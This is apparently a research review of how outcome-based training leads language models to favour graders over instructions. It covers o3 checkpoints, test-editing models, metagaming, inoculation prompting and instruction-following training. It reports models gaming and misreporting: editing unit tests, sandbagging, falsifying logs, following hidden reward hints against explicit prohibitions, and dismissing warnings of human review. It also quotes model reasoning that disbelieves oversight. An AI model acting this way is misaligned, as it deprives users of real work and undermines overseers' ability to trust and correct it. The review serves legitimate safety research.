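A more direct comparison comes from two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the only reward. Both had learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problem. Højmark and colleagues measured the grader gap in each model before and after this training. They used the documents they had written for o3, which never mention editing tests.

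On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Measured against users alone, the gap rose from 29 to 83 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 in Kimi K2.5. Learning only to overwrite test files would not explain why a model follows a grader's preference about loops. Training gpt-oss-120b on a grader it could cheat therefore appears to have taught it more than how to cheat, as premise 5 requires.

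The Kimi result suggests that similar training can leave a model with a mostly narrow habit. Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned faster and reasoned more openly about reward, so the two assessments agree. The difference may come from the models' tendencies before training, since the original gpt-oss-120b already tended to favor the grader and the original Kimi hardly did. On the Broken Promises task, the Kimi model's gaps were small or negative, partly because it almost never used one of the styles there.

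An unplanned observation fits the broader reading of gpt-oss-120b. In a check on what the cheating model remembered, the researchers asked it plain questions about which coding style users prefer. In about a quarter of its replies it gave no usable answer, typically because it had gone looking for one in a repository or on a website that didn't exist. One attempt began, "We need to browse repository for RLVR references." (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as unit tests.)

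### How far to trust the grader gap

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to favour the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method should show each version favouring the party it was trained to favour. It did so for the grader and leadership versions on all four main evaluations. The user version favoured users on the short Python tasks, but slightly favoured the grader on the other three evaluations.

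The researchers blame the version of the model trained to please users, not the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and OpenAI had trained it to rank the company's policies above users' requests, so training it to please users worked against both tendencies. When asked directly whom it served, this version named users 82% of the time, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader 99% of the time. Its gap did move towards users on all four evaluations, as it should have. Even so, a positive grader gap is poor evidence by itself that a model puts the grader first. A change in the gap between checkpoints is better evidence, because any bias in the documents affects both.

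Low recall is a more serious problem. In their written reasoning, the o3 checkpoints often mentioned the grader's supposed preferences but hardly ever mentioned anyone else's. The method depends on the model recalling preferences that conflict. If it recalls only that the grader likes single quotes, it may assume that everyone else does too, and belief transfer returns. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalls the grader's preference but not the leadership's.

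However, failing to recall the other party's preference may itself be a sign of whose preferences the model tries to satisfy. The version of gpt-oss-120b that satisfied the preference of OpenAI's leadership stated EU law's preference correctly only 27% of the time after reading both sets of documents, but every time after reading the EU documents alone. In 18% of the answers examined more closely, it recalled both preferences but still gave the leadership's. The o3 checkpoints could also usually say what each party wanted when asked directly, but they didn't bring up the other parties' preferences while coding.

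The late checkpoint also mentioned the implanted preferences more often than the early one. In the ten added tasks, among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned them rose from about 1% to 11%. More frequent recall would make the model respond more to the preferences, regardless of why it follows them. To check whether this explained the result, Højmark and colleagues kept only answers that recalled at least one preference correctly and none incorrectly. The grader's advantage over each of the other authorities still grew, with an estimated probability above 99% in each comparison. But on each added task this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, and on several tasks none, so the comparison rests on a small and unusual group.

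The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations more convincingly. The trend appeared among answers of similar length and in both plain percentages and log-odds. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did, but the difference was similar for every authority. The trend might still arise because a grader is more closely related to programming than a company's leadership is. The researchers proposed testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they haven't run that test.

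The largest limitation for the argument about instructions is that the "users" in the documents are programmers in general, and nobody in the tasks asked for loops or comprehensions. A model could favor the grader's preference over that of programmers in general and still do exactly what its own user requests.

### When the conflict is in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tested the checkpoints with the conflict stated in the prompt, but this didn't reproduce the trend. Both checkpoints favoured the grader, and the early one did so more strongly when the conflict appeared in the system's or developer's part of the prompt. When it appeared in the user's part, the late checkpoint favoured the grader over users by 69 points, compared with 56 for the early one, but the two favoured it about equally over OpenAI's leadership. Five further tests, including one in which the user asked for the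 opposite of the style the grader was said to prefer, also showed no consistent order between the checkpoints.

The researchers attribute this to growing suspicion of the test over the run. Small changes to the prompt can alter such results considerably. In the same measurement on GPT-5.5, a later and safety-trained model, the two grader gaps were +19 and +40 points when the conflict was in the user's part of the prompt. After the researchers added a one-line label suggesting a hidden catch, the gaps were −9 and −5.

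This is a fair reason to distrust tests of this kind. But part of the case against them is that they failed to show the increase the researchers expected, and the same argument could be used to dismiss any inconvenient result. For now, the evidence that o3 became more sensitive to graders over the run depends heavily on the measure used.

The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general. It scored lower than the early one on IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, such as length limits. Training on outcomes alone could have directly caused this decline. A late checkpoint might therefore break instructions more often without reasoning about the grader at all.

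### An even number or an odd one

*A Toy Environment for Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler conflict. The user asks for either an even number or an odd one, and a stray tag in the prompt suggests that the reward goes to the other kind. The task is easy and the model doesn't have to guess what the grader rewards, so it only has to choose between following the user's request and following the tag.

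Accounts of the task differ on whether the user asked for an odd or even number. In the transcript described earlier, where the model answers 4, the user asks for an odd number and the tag rewards even ones. The toy-environment post counts an odd answer as following the hint, so its user must have asked for an even number, and the appendix to Højmark and colleagues' paper describes the task that way too. The researchers may have used both versions, and in each the user's request conflicts with what is rewarded.

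The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3 did, under several wordings of the instruction. To test whether it was treating the hint like a clue in a puzzle, assuming that anything so conspicuous must be there for a reason, the researchers renamed the field that held the hint. When they called it "cost" or "loss", which are normally minimized, the model didn't pursue it. When they called it "score" or "grade", the model pursued it increasingly as training went on. General carelessness about instructions wouldn't produce this pattern, because it would make the model ignore the user just as often whatever the field was called.

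The model would also work to find out what the tag contained. The researchers rewrote the hint in brainfuck, a programming language known to be extremely hard to reason in. By the end of the run, the model could decode the hint by reasoning alone, and it then followed it.

Next they told the model, in increasingly strong terms, not to use the hint and that doing so would be misaligned. The late checkpoint still used it some of the time. This is the most direct evidence from the o3 run for the central claim, because the instruction explicitly forbids what the apparent grader rewards. The instruction may still have had some effect.

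The researchers then added a line saying that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. Such checks should affect what a reward-maximising agent does. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the tag describing the real grader and a 10% probability to the grader enforcing the instruction. Let q be the share of responses checked, and assume a failed check means no reward. Following the hint then earns 0.9 × (1 − q) on average, while following the instruction earns 0.1, so the hint is the better choice only if q is below about 89%.

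The late checkpoint responded somewhat to the stated rate, but it sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. It also did so when told that a human would read its reasoning after any violation. Either following such hints had become partly a habit, or the model didn't believe the warnings. Its reasoning often suggests disbelief. In one excerpt it wondered whether the testers had too much data to review, and in another it wrote, "So they purposely mention to scare but there is no actual human review."

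The model had therefore accepted one unsupported claim in its prompt, about the reward, and rejected another, about the review. An agent that weighs everything it reads as evidence about the grader could do this if training had often rewarded it for acting on hints and seldom punished it for ignoring threats. A model looking for an excuse to follow the hint could also do this.

A reader of the post argued that a scheming model wouldn't expose itself for such a trivial prize, so the behaviour suggests a model that just wants reward on the current task. The author replied that the model often convinced itself that the testers wanted it to use the hint, or that nobody would catch it, so it may not have thought it was exposing anything. If the model sincerely believed that its user wanted it to follow the hint, it misread the instruction rather than overriding it, which also matters for premise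 4. A misreading is less plausible when the prompt plainly forbids using the hint, but these prompts are strange enough that some confusion is possible.

### More thought about graders, with mixed effects on behaviour

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of metagaming in the same run, which measured how often the model's written reasoning referred to scoring or oversight outside the task as described. This is relevant to premise 3, that the agent can detect or guess what the grader checks, because it shows whether the model's reasoning includes attempts to do so.

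Metagaming rose on both capability and alignment evaluations. A narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model suspects that someone is testing its alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment evaluations, although the run included no training on alignment. It stayed at zero on capability evaluations. The model apparently became more inclined to consider whether it was being tested, but when asked afterwards to tell real tasks from tests, it was not much better at the end of this period than at the beginning.

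Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise in metagaming, which increased steadily in Log Falsification while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. The model also searched its environment more often for a file that might contain a grader. It used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" rarely at first, then more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be judging its work.

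A task's incentives affected how much the model reasoned about being evaluated. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model answers questions after learning that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above a certain threshold. This reasoning rose significantly over the training run. When the researchers changed the rule so that a score below the threshold would stop deployment, the rise disappeared, although the model still knew it was taking a test. The model therefore wasn't simply picking up a habit of mentioning tests.

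The model's increased reasoning about oversight didn't consistently change its actions. In a test where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, misaligned actions fluctuated over the run but ended close to where they started. In many other alignment tests, they rose or stayed high. Højmark and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their tests of reward-seeking. The late checkpoint searched for grading files more often than the early one, but the two were about equally likely to say they were trying to satisfy a grader, or to act as though they were. So reasoning about graders is weak evidence for premise 4, which concerns what the agent does in a conflict.

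After this run, o3 went through safety training before OpenAI released it. The effect varied from one test to another:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

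The Log Falsification result could mean that safety training replaced reasoning about graders with a real concern for honest records, or that the model still thinks about graders but has stopped writing it down. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. In the Impossible Coding Task, a software problem with no solution, nearly all the metagaming remained. Later training didn't reliably remove what the model had learned about graders during capabilities training.

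Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The samples were recent, so they probably came from newer models than o3. The percentages include only cases that an automatic filter caught before reviewers confirmed them.

### What could have caused the change

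The metagaming study reports that the rate of successful reward hacking OpenAI observed stayed very low across all the training environments in this part of the run. This complicates the argument, because if the model hardly ever earned reward by cheating, the updates had few chances to reinforce cheating. Yet by the end, the model was willing to break a promise when it thought the grader would reward that.

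Attention to graders could have grown on tasks where the grader and the instruction agreed, because running the tests catches mistakes. Narrow tests could also have contributed, since few people would call it a hack to guess the exact warning text in the pandas task. Some cheating may also have gone unnoticed.

If either of the first two explanations is right, the habit formed mostly where the instruction agreed with the grader or left something out, and the model showed its willingness to disobey only when researchers created a conflict. In that case, Premise 4 would be wrong about how the habit arises, though not necessarily about what the agent ends up doing, and removing every contradictory task from a training set might not prevent the habit. Redwood's two models developed it differently, since their training did reward cheating. The stronger model shows by far the larger change in the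 grader gap.

The o3 checkpoints aren't enough to decide between these explanations, because many things changed together during the run. The model became more capable, more suspicious of tests, and less reliable at following simple instructions. There was no second run with the same starting model and a better grader, so nobody can say how much of the change came from faults in the grading. A single run also can't show how much came from chance.

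OpenAI has also seen metagaming rise in more recent runs, and it saw reasoning about reward increase when it gave safety-trained models further capabilities training, though it hasn't studied this second effect in depth. Together with Anthropic's findings on Claude, these reports make it unlikely that o3 was a fluke. But they concern how much models think about graders, and the only evidence that the grader gap rises over a production run comes from o3. To learn whether the instruction loses influence because the reward ignores it, researchers would have to vary how the reward relates to the instruction while training the same model.

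## Changing the instruction while keeping the reward

Several groups have trained models on tasks where cheating earns reward and varied only what the instruction said about cheating. If an agent learns to discount instructions because the reward contradicts them, an instruction that permits the rewarded behaviour should do less damage than one that forbids it. Developers could also change the reward to check compliance, but these experiments keep it the same.

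### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Two teams (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues) proposed the technique in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In the training prompts, developers ask for the bad behaviour they expect the model to learn, and they leave that request out when they use the model. Wichers and colleagues write that "we modify our instructions to align with our oversight," whereas developers normally repair a faulty grader to match the instruction.

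They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, an open base model, on Python solutions that hard-coded the answer to the one visible test. One version was trained with ordinary prompts, and others with an added line such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". When later tested with ordinary prompts, the versions trained with such a line hacked less and solved more problems than the version trained without one. With two of the four wordings, the model ended up better than it had started, although every training example was a hack. Unrelated additions, such as a request not to write C#, worked much worse.

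Tan and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated this in GPT-4.1. A prompt that described the model's code as often containing subtle errors had the same effect, but a placebo with similar wording and no mention of errors did not. The prompts didn't stop the models from learning the narrow behaviour itself. Models trained with them still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, and those trained on reward hacks still hacked.

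Tan and colleagues suggest that permission makes the training data less surprising to the model, so training changes it less. Suppose a model would hard-code an answer 2% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 60% of the time with permission. If hard-coding is one of two options, a training example of it pushes the model towards it in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model would already hard-code. That is 0.98 without permission and 0.40 with it. Consistent with this, Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which drew out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to protect better against learning it, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the Qwen-2 model, no prompt drew out any hacking before training, yet some still protected the model.

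The technique slightly impaired instruction-following in some cases. Inoculated training on correct code didn't change Qwen-2's score on IFEval, but inoculated training on clean Reddit replies lowered it. Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to misbehave on request. In preliminary runs, the protection also weakened with longer training, perhaps because the model gradually lost its original understanding of the prompt.

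### Permission during reinforcement learning

Those two papers used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and no grader scores its attempts. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested telling a model that it may hack during reinforcement learning. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks and trained it on coding environments that Anthropic uses in production. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that the model began to consider malicious goals and to sabotage research when it learned to hack.

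The team then compared five additions to the system prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that framing hacking as acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. Mowshowitz quotes Yo Shavit's explanation that a model told it will be rewarded for one thing and then rewarded for another "will learn you're its adversary".

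Others have tried to reproduce the effect on open models. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) used Anthropic's wording, including the sentence "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) compared prompts that forbade, condemned, allowed or requested hacking with a prompt that had a neutral addition and one that had no addition. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025) tested permission to hack as one of several remedies, and Khalifa and colleagues tried it on their number puzzle.

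| Study | Model | Training tasks | Result once the permission was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic model | Production coding environments | Broad misalignment 75–90% lower |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | 103 coding problems with wrong tests | Broad misalignment close to that of models that never hacked |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo-7B | Programming contests with three loopholes | No clear benefit |
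| Khalifa and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | Number puzzle with an editable test | Almost no hacking |
| Wong and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | LeetCode problems with a replaceable test function | Modest and variable reduction in hacking, with some loss of coding skill |

The first three rows measure broad misalignment, such as blackmail or framing a colleague. The last two measure whether the agent still cheats, which is closer to the question of instructions and graders. Khalifa and colleagues had the cleanest result, but their permission described the exact loophole, which developers usually can't do for a hack they haven't found.

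In Golechha and colleagues' experiment, two measures of misalignment were highest with the prompts that permitted hacking, the opposite of what the argument predicts. They ran each prompt once, with a KL penalty that they later suspected of suppressing misalignment, so the result is weak evidence against the argument.

Their main runs are more informative about premise 4. The system prompt described the hacks and told the model not to use them, yet all four models they trained learned to hack under most settings of the KL penalty. In the six-prompt comparison, the model learned to hack under every wording, soonest when the prompt asked for hacking. This is what Rad and colleagues' equation would suggest if the wording sets only how often the agent hacks at first. The agent ends up with the behaviour that is rewarded, and the instruction changes how long it takes to get there.

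### Generating under one instruction and training under another

Inoculated reinforcement learning uses the same prompt, which permits misbehaviour, to generate the agent's attempt and to compute the update. Recontextualization, which Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a different prompt for each step. As Dubiński and colleagues describe it, the model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. Training then treats the answer as a response to a prompt that permits misbehaviour.

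If a is the attempt, x the prompt that produced it, and x′ the new prompt, the update uses the gradient of log π(a | x′) instead of the gradient of log π(a | x).

| Method | Prompt when the model answers | Prompt in the update |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Neutral | Neutral |
| Inoculation during reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking |
| Recontextualization | Discourages hacking | Permits hacking |
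| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | Neutral |

According to Dubiński and colleagues, recontextualization teaches models to resist misbehaviour even when the instructions permit it. This deliberately makes models less obedient, which helps prevent cheating, but a user who really wants a throwaway script that passes one test might not get it.

Changing the prompt after an episode is finished doesn't always work. MacDiarmid and colleagues also took finished episodes, inserted a statement that hacking was okay, and fine-tuned a model on the result. Dubiński and colleagues report that the model was still misaligned, especially on agentic tasks. One possible reason is that the original hacks happened without permission. Training can strengthen the link between permission and hacking when an agent hacks because the prompt allows it, but if the agent would have hacked anyway, training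 may just strengthen its general tendency to hack.

### Only correct answers, and more hacking

The last row of the table is the hardest case for the argument. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. In the system prompt, they urged the model to pass the tests "even if you must special-case your solution" and warned that it would get no reward otherwise. The model hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only honest ones, which they checked with a language-model judge and by hand. This left 146 answers.

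The hacking rate fell in a copy of the model fine-tuned on these answers with the original system prompt. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same answers without that prompt, hacked significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though it had never trained on a hack.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the answers. Half of the retained answers mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified a test as wrong. In one, the model recognized that a test expected the wrong minimum of three numbers, considered a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Training without the original prompt taught the model to think about the tests unprompted, whereas with that prompt it could have learned to link such thoughts to the instruction.

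Azarbal and colleagues report that this raised hacking nearly as much as ordinary training on hacks alone. A reader pointed out that the comparison is unfair, because the model trained on hacks had kept the prompt that asked for them, which in effect inoculated it. The effect also depended on the model. The same 146 answers raised hacking in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before training. Even in those two models, removing the prompt left more hacking than keeping it. The researchers hadn't trained a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would test their explanation directly.

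Premise 2 is that the grader and the instruction sometimes conflict in training. Here they never conflicted over a result, because the filter accepted only what a plain reading of the task required. A tendency to hack can therefore develop without such conflicts, and fixing every test might not be enough to prevent it.

This result does not apply directly to ordinary reinforcement learning. Azarbal and colleagues say their mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. In their experiment, a prompt led the model to think about tests, and fine-tuning then reinforced everything in the retained answers. In GRPO, by contrast, the updates to thoughts that are equally common in passing and failing attempts roughly cancel out.

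*Steering RL Training* describes a case in which the prompt did not change. Qwen3-4B could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After training without safeguards, it successfully cheated in 79%. Wong and colleagues then used a monitor that made no mistakes to remove every successful cheat from the updates. Cheating still rose to 0.9%, and attempts to replace the test function became more common.

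Selection may explain this. Suppose eight of sixteen attempts replace the function and eight don't, and two in each half contain correct code. The six replacements with wrong code are successful cheats, so the monitor removes them. Of the ten attempts left, both replacements pass but only two of the other eight do. The GRPO formula gives each replacement an advantage of +1.22 and the others an average of −0.31, so training favours tampering because the filter has left it correlated with correct code. If the six cheats had stayed in the group with a reward of zero, the two halves would have had equal success rates and the incentive to tamper would have disappeared. Wong and colleagues found that penalising cheats worked better than removing them, and kept cheating at about zero.

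Mowshowitz reports a similar contrast at Anthropic, where removing examples of hacking from the training data didn't help but making the hacks impossible did. When hacks worked only half the time, the harm was roughly half as large. Disagreement between the instruction and the grader still matters a great deal, but premise 2 is too narrow, because attention to the grader can also grow when a filter makes that attention appear to help.

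### Two readings of the same result

One could take the inoculation results as evidence that instructions have a strong effect. The grader rewards the same acts with or without permission, yet a sentence or two can change how the model behaves afterwards. The formula for a* doesn't predict this. If every training prompt contains the same permission, P(x | g, o) is the same for every grader, so the permission carries no information about which grader the agent faces. The formula also doesn't specify what an agent should do with prompts that never appeared in training. The change in behavior has to come from how the starting model interpreted the words. The failure of Tan and colleagues' placebo also suggests this.

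Alternatively, permission may work because the instructions and the grader no longer conflict. An agent that hacks against its instructions learns that disobedience is rewarded. If the instructions permit the hack, the agent is obeying them when it hacks, so nothing in the episode teaches it to discount instructions. The argument predicts this effect, which fits the results from Anthropic and from Jose and Stastny.

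The second reading explains more of what happens during training. Forbidding hacks didn't stop Golechha and colleagues' models from learning them, which would be surprising if the instruction had firm authority over the agent. But the second reading can't explain the perfect-labels experiment, where changing the prompt changed what the model learned even though there was no divergence to hide. The most plausible combination of the two readings is that a model starts with a strong disposition to interpret its actions in light of the instruction, and that training weakens this disposition where disobedience is rewarded, until the instruction is only weak evidence.

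None of these studies directly measured how much weight the model gives the instruction. A better test would train two copies of a model on the same hacks, give only one of them permission to hack, and compare their grader gaps, as Højmark and colleagues did for models before and after they learned to cheat. The gaps should be similar if permission only prevents broader malicious behavior, but the copy with permission should have the smaller gap if permission preserves the weight the model gives instructions.

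### Permission as a trigger

Permission may also work by confining a behaviour to prompts that resemble the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that training with even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a learned trait from appearing when that prompt is absent. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore be unrelated to permission. Varying the prompt's wording during training reduced this effect.

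Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can retain a behavior that inoculation appears to have removed. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that leads models to adopt Hitler's persona when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. When they added "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts, most of the resulting models almost never did so without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", brought the persona back in some models.

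An instruction that triggers the behaviour it forbids is acting as a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that negating an inoculation prompt often still elicited the misbehaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts recovered more of the suppressed behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced, and this similarity predicted recovery better than similarity of wording did. The models seem to use such prompts partly as evidence of which kind of training task they are in, which is close to how the argument expects an agent to use an instruction.

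The problem may be smaller in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and usually reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues imitated each condition with fine-tuning, but didn't test reinforcement learning itself. When GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt triggered misaligned replies 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. The harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered any misaligned replies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included reasoning reduced the rate of triggered misaligned replies from 18.4% to 3.1%.

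### Choosing which motive the reward strengthens

Inoculation doesn't reliably stop a model from cheating once deployed. Redwood Research notes in *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* that Anthropic's inoculated models still cheated after training. So did Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic probably trained with inoculation. As a second defence, Redwood proposes assuming that some flawed rewards will remain in training and trying to choose which motive they strengthen.

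The chosen motive is a desire to score well on the current task, by whatever scoring the user describes. Developers would give the model this desire before reinforcement learning, through synthetic documents, example reasoning or a written specification of how the model should behave. When a hack later earned reward, training would strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a desire for power or a general disposition to misbehave. Redwood compares the motive to a dam's spillway, which carries off floodwater before it can damage the dam.

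Developers would then satisfy the agent's wish for a high score at deployment by telling it that it will get full marks whatever it does. If the agent believes this, E[R | a, x, o] is the same for every action, so the wish gives it no reason to prefer a hack to an honest attempt, and its choice would depend on its other motives. The agent would have to trust what developers told it about scoring, which the late o3 checkpoint often didn't do when its prompt warned of human review.

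The plan also requires some good motives to survive training, and Redwood is unsure that they would. A wish to score well is enough alone to earn full reward, so it might displace those motives. The plan would do nothing about hacks that had become reflexive, and making score-seeking acceptable could lead the model to hack earlier and more often. A satisfied agent might also stop trying hard. Redwood was already running experiments when it published the proposal but had no results yet.

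Jose and Stastny's experiment gives some reason for doubt. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then described hacking favorably, even when challenged. Yet after it learned to hack, it was more misaligned than models that had learned to hack without the documents (scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). The same permission had worked when it was given in the prompt.

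Documents did work when they created a new association. After training on 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, the view that results alone make an act right, the model became more consequentialist once it learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can override one from pretraining, at least in this one model and at this scale. A spillway would need to add a link between hacking and a harmless wish for high marks, and also weaken the existing link between hacking and misbehaviour.

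## Training that rewards following instructions

The experiments with permissive prompts changed the wording of the prompts but not the reward. Developers can also use the same prompts and make the reward depend on whether the agent followed its instructions. Most commercial agents get some training of this kind as well as training on tests, so the argument about graders has to account for both.

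### Demonstrations and preferences

The basic recipe is older than coding agents. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, introduced InstructGPT, a family of models trained with people in the loop to follow users' intentions. People write good answers to many requests, and the model learns to imitate them. People then compare several of the model's own answers to one request, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. It gives answer a to request x a score r(x, a), and its training fits the scores so that

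P(a preferred to b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b))))

matches what people chose. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A later shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of answers directly.

In this recipe the score, r(x, a), depends on the request, so rewriting the request changes the score even if the answer stays the same. Rewriting a GitHub issue, by contrast, doesn't change how a test suite scores a patch. People can still reward an answer that only looks right, as they did with the claw held in front of the camera.

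Preference training often comes before reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. An assistant can therefore start the later stage with a strong habit of doing what people ask, then train for a long time on tasks where the reward does nothing to maintain that habit.

### Whether reasoning training erodes obedience

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with MathIF, a benchmark of 420 mathematics problems. Each problem has one to three constraints that a short program can check, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The main score is the share of answers that meet every constraint, whether or not the mathematics is correct.

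They trained four small open models on mathematics problems in three ways: by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, by imitating a stronger model's long solutions, and by imitation followed by reinforcement learning.

| Model | Before training | Reinforcement learning only | Imitation only | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0% | 9.5% | 7.9% | 7.9% |
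| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3% | 8.3% | 7.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Every figure fell, but most fell only slightly. With reinforcement learning alone, the first model lost two problems out of 420. Only Qwen2.5-7B's drop, from 67 problems to 44, is larger than chance would usually produce. In three of the four models, imitation lowered the figure more than reinforcement learning did. The argument about graders gives no reason to expect this, because imitation involved no reward beyond the removal of wrong solutions.

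Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning is the cause. When a model thinks for thousands of words between reading a constraint and writing its answer, it may lose track of the constraint. They tested this by training another small model with the same reward for correct answers but different limits on length. The share of answers meeting every constraint rose from 17.1% to 19.1% with a limit of about 1,000 tokens, but fell to 14.3% with a limit of about 8,000. The reward ignored constraints in both runs, so that alone can't explain the fall. With the short limit, however, the model's average score on mathematics benchmarks dropped from 36% to 29%.

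Repeating the constraint at the end of the reasoning also helped. It raised Qwen3-32B's compliance from 43.8% to 59.3%, while correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Forgetting explains the gain more easily than learned indifference to constraints does, although the model might also treat a repeated constraint as more likely to be checked.

*When Thinking Fails* (2025) studied 15 models and found that reasoning before answering can make a model worse at following instructions. This effect comes from how the model is used and can appear without further training. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested instructions about the reasoning itself, such as which language to think in, and found that every open reasoning model it tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases. Outcome graders usually score only the final answer, so one would expect instructions about the reasoning to have the least influence after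 training. But models also get little practice at following such instructions, which could also explain the low compliance.

MathIF is weak evidence for premise 4 for another reason. The training data were ordinary mathematics problems, so the models had few opportunities to earn reward by breaking a constraint. Their decline in following instructions looks more like a skill lost through lack of practice than a sign that they learned to break constraints for reward. Either could explain the late o3 checkpoint's lower score on IFEval.

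The erosion also seems avoidable. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) used a reasoning model's own internal signals as a reward for following instructions. This training significantly improved instruction-following while maintaining reasoning performance.

### Constraints that a program can check

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, put constraints into the reward directly. They took ordinary requests from a public dataset and appended up to six constraints to each, leaving out combinations that contradict one another. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a Python function checked each constraint. The reward was

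R = Σ_i w_i v_i

where v_i is 1 if the answer meets constraint i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight on that constraint. GRPO then updated the model in the usual way.

The team measured the result on two benchmarks. IFEval has 25 types of constraint, all of which appeared in training. IFBench, which it built, has 58 types that did not, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Training raised the score of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench.

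The model had therefore learned something that carried over to unfamiliar constraints. Training on more types of constraint helped, and so did putting more constraints in each prompt, even more than the benchmarks use. But models trained on one range of numbers, such as a maximum of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits below 20 than models whose training included those lower limits.

Reinforcement learning also did better than preference training on the same prompts with the same checks. Starting from the same model, DPO left the IFEval score at about 80, while GRPO raised it to about 90. On IFBench the difference was only about one point. *VerIF* (2025) offers one reason to expect reinforcement learning to work well here. When two models had 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, their success rates were more than 20% higher than with one attempt, so they could already produce compliant answers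 that training could make more common.

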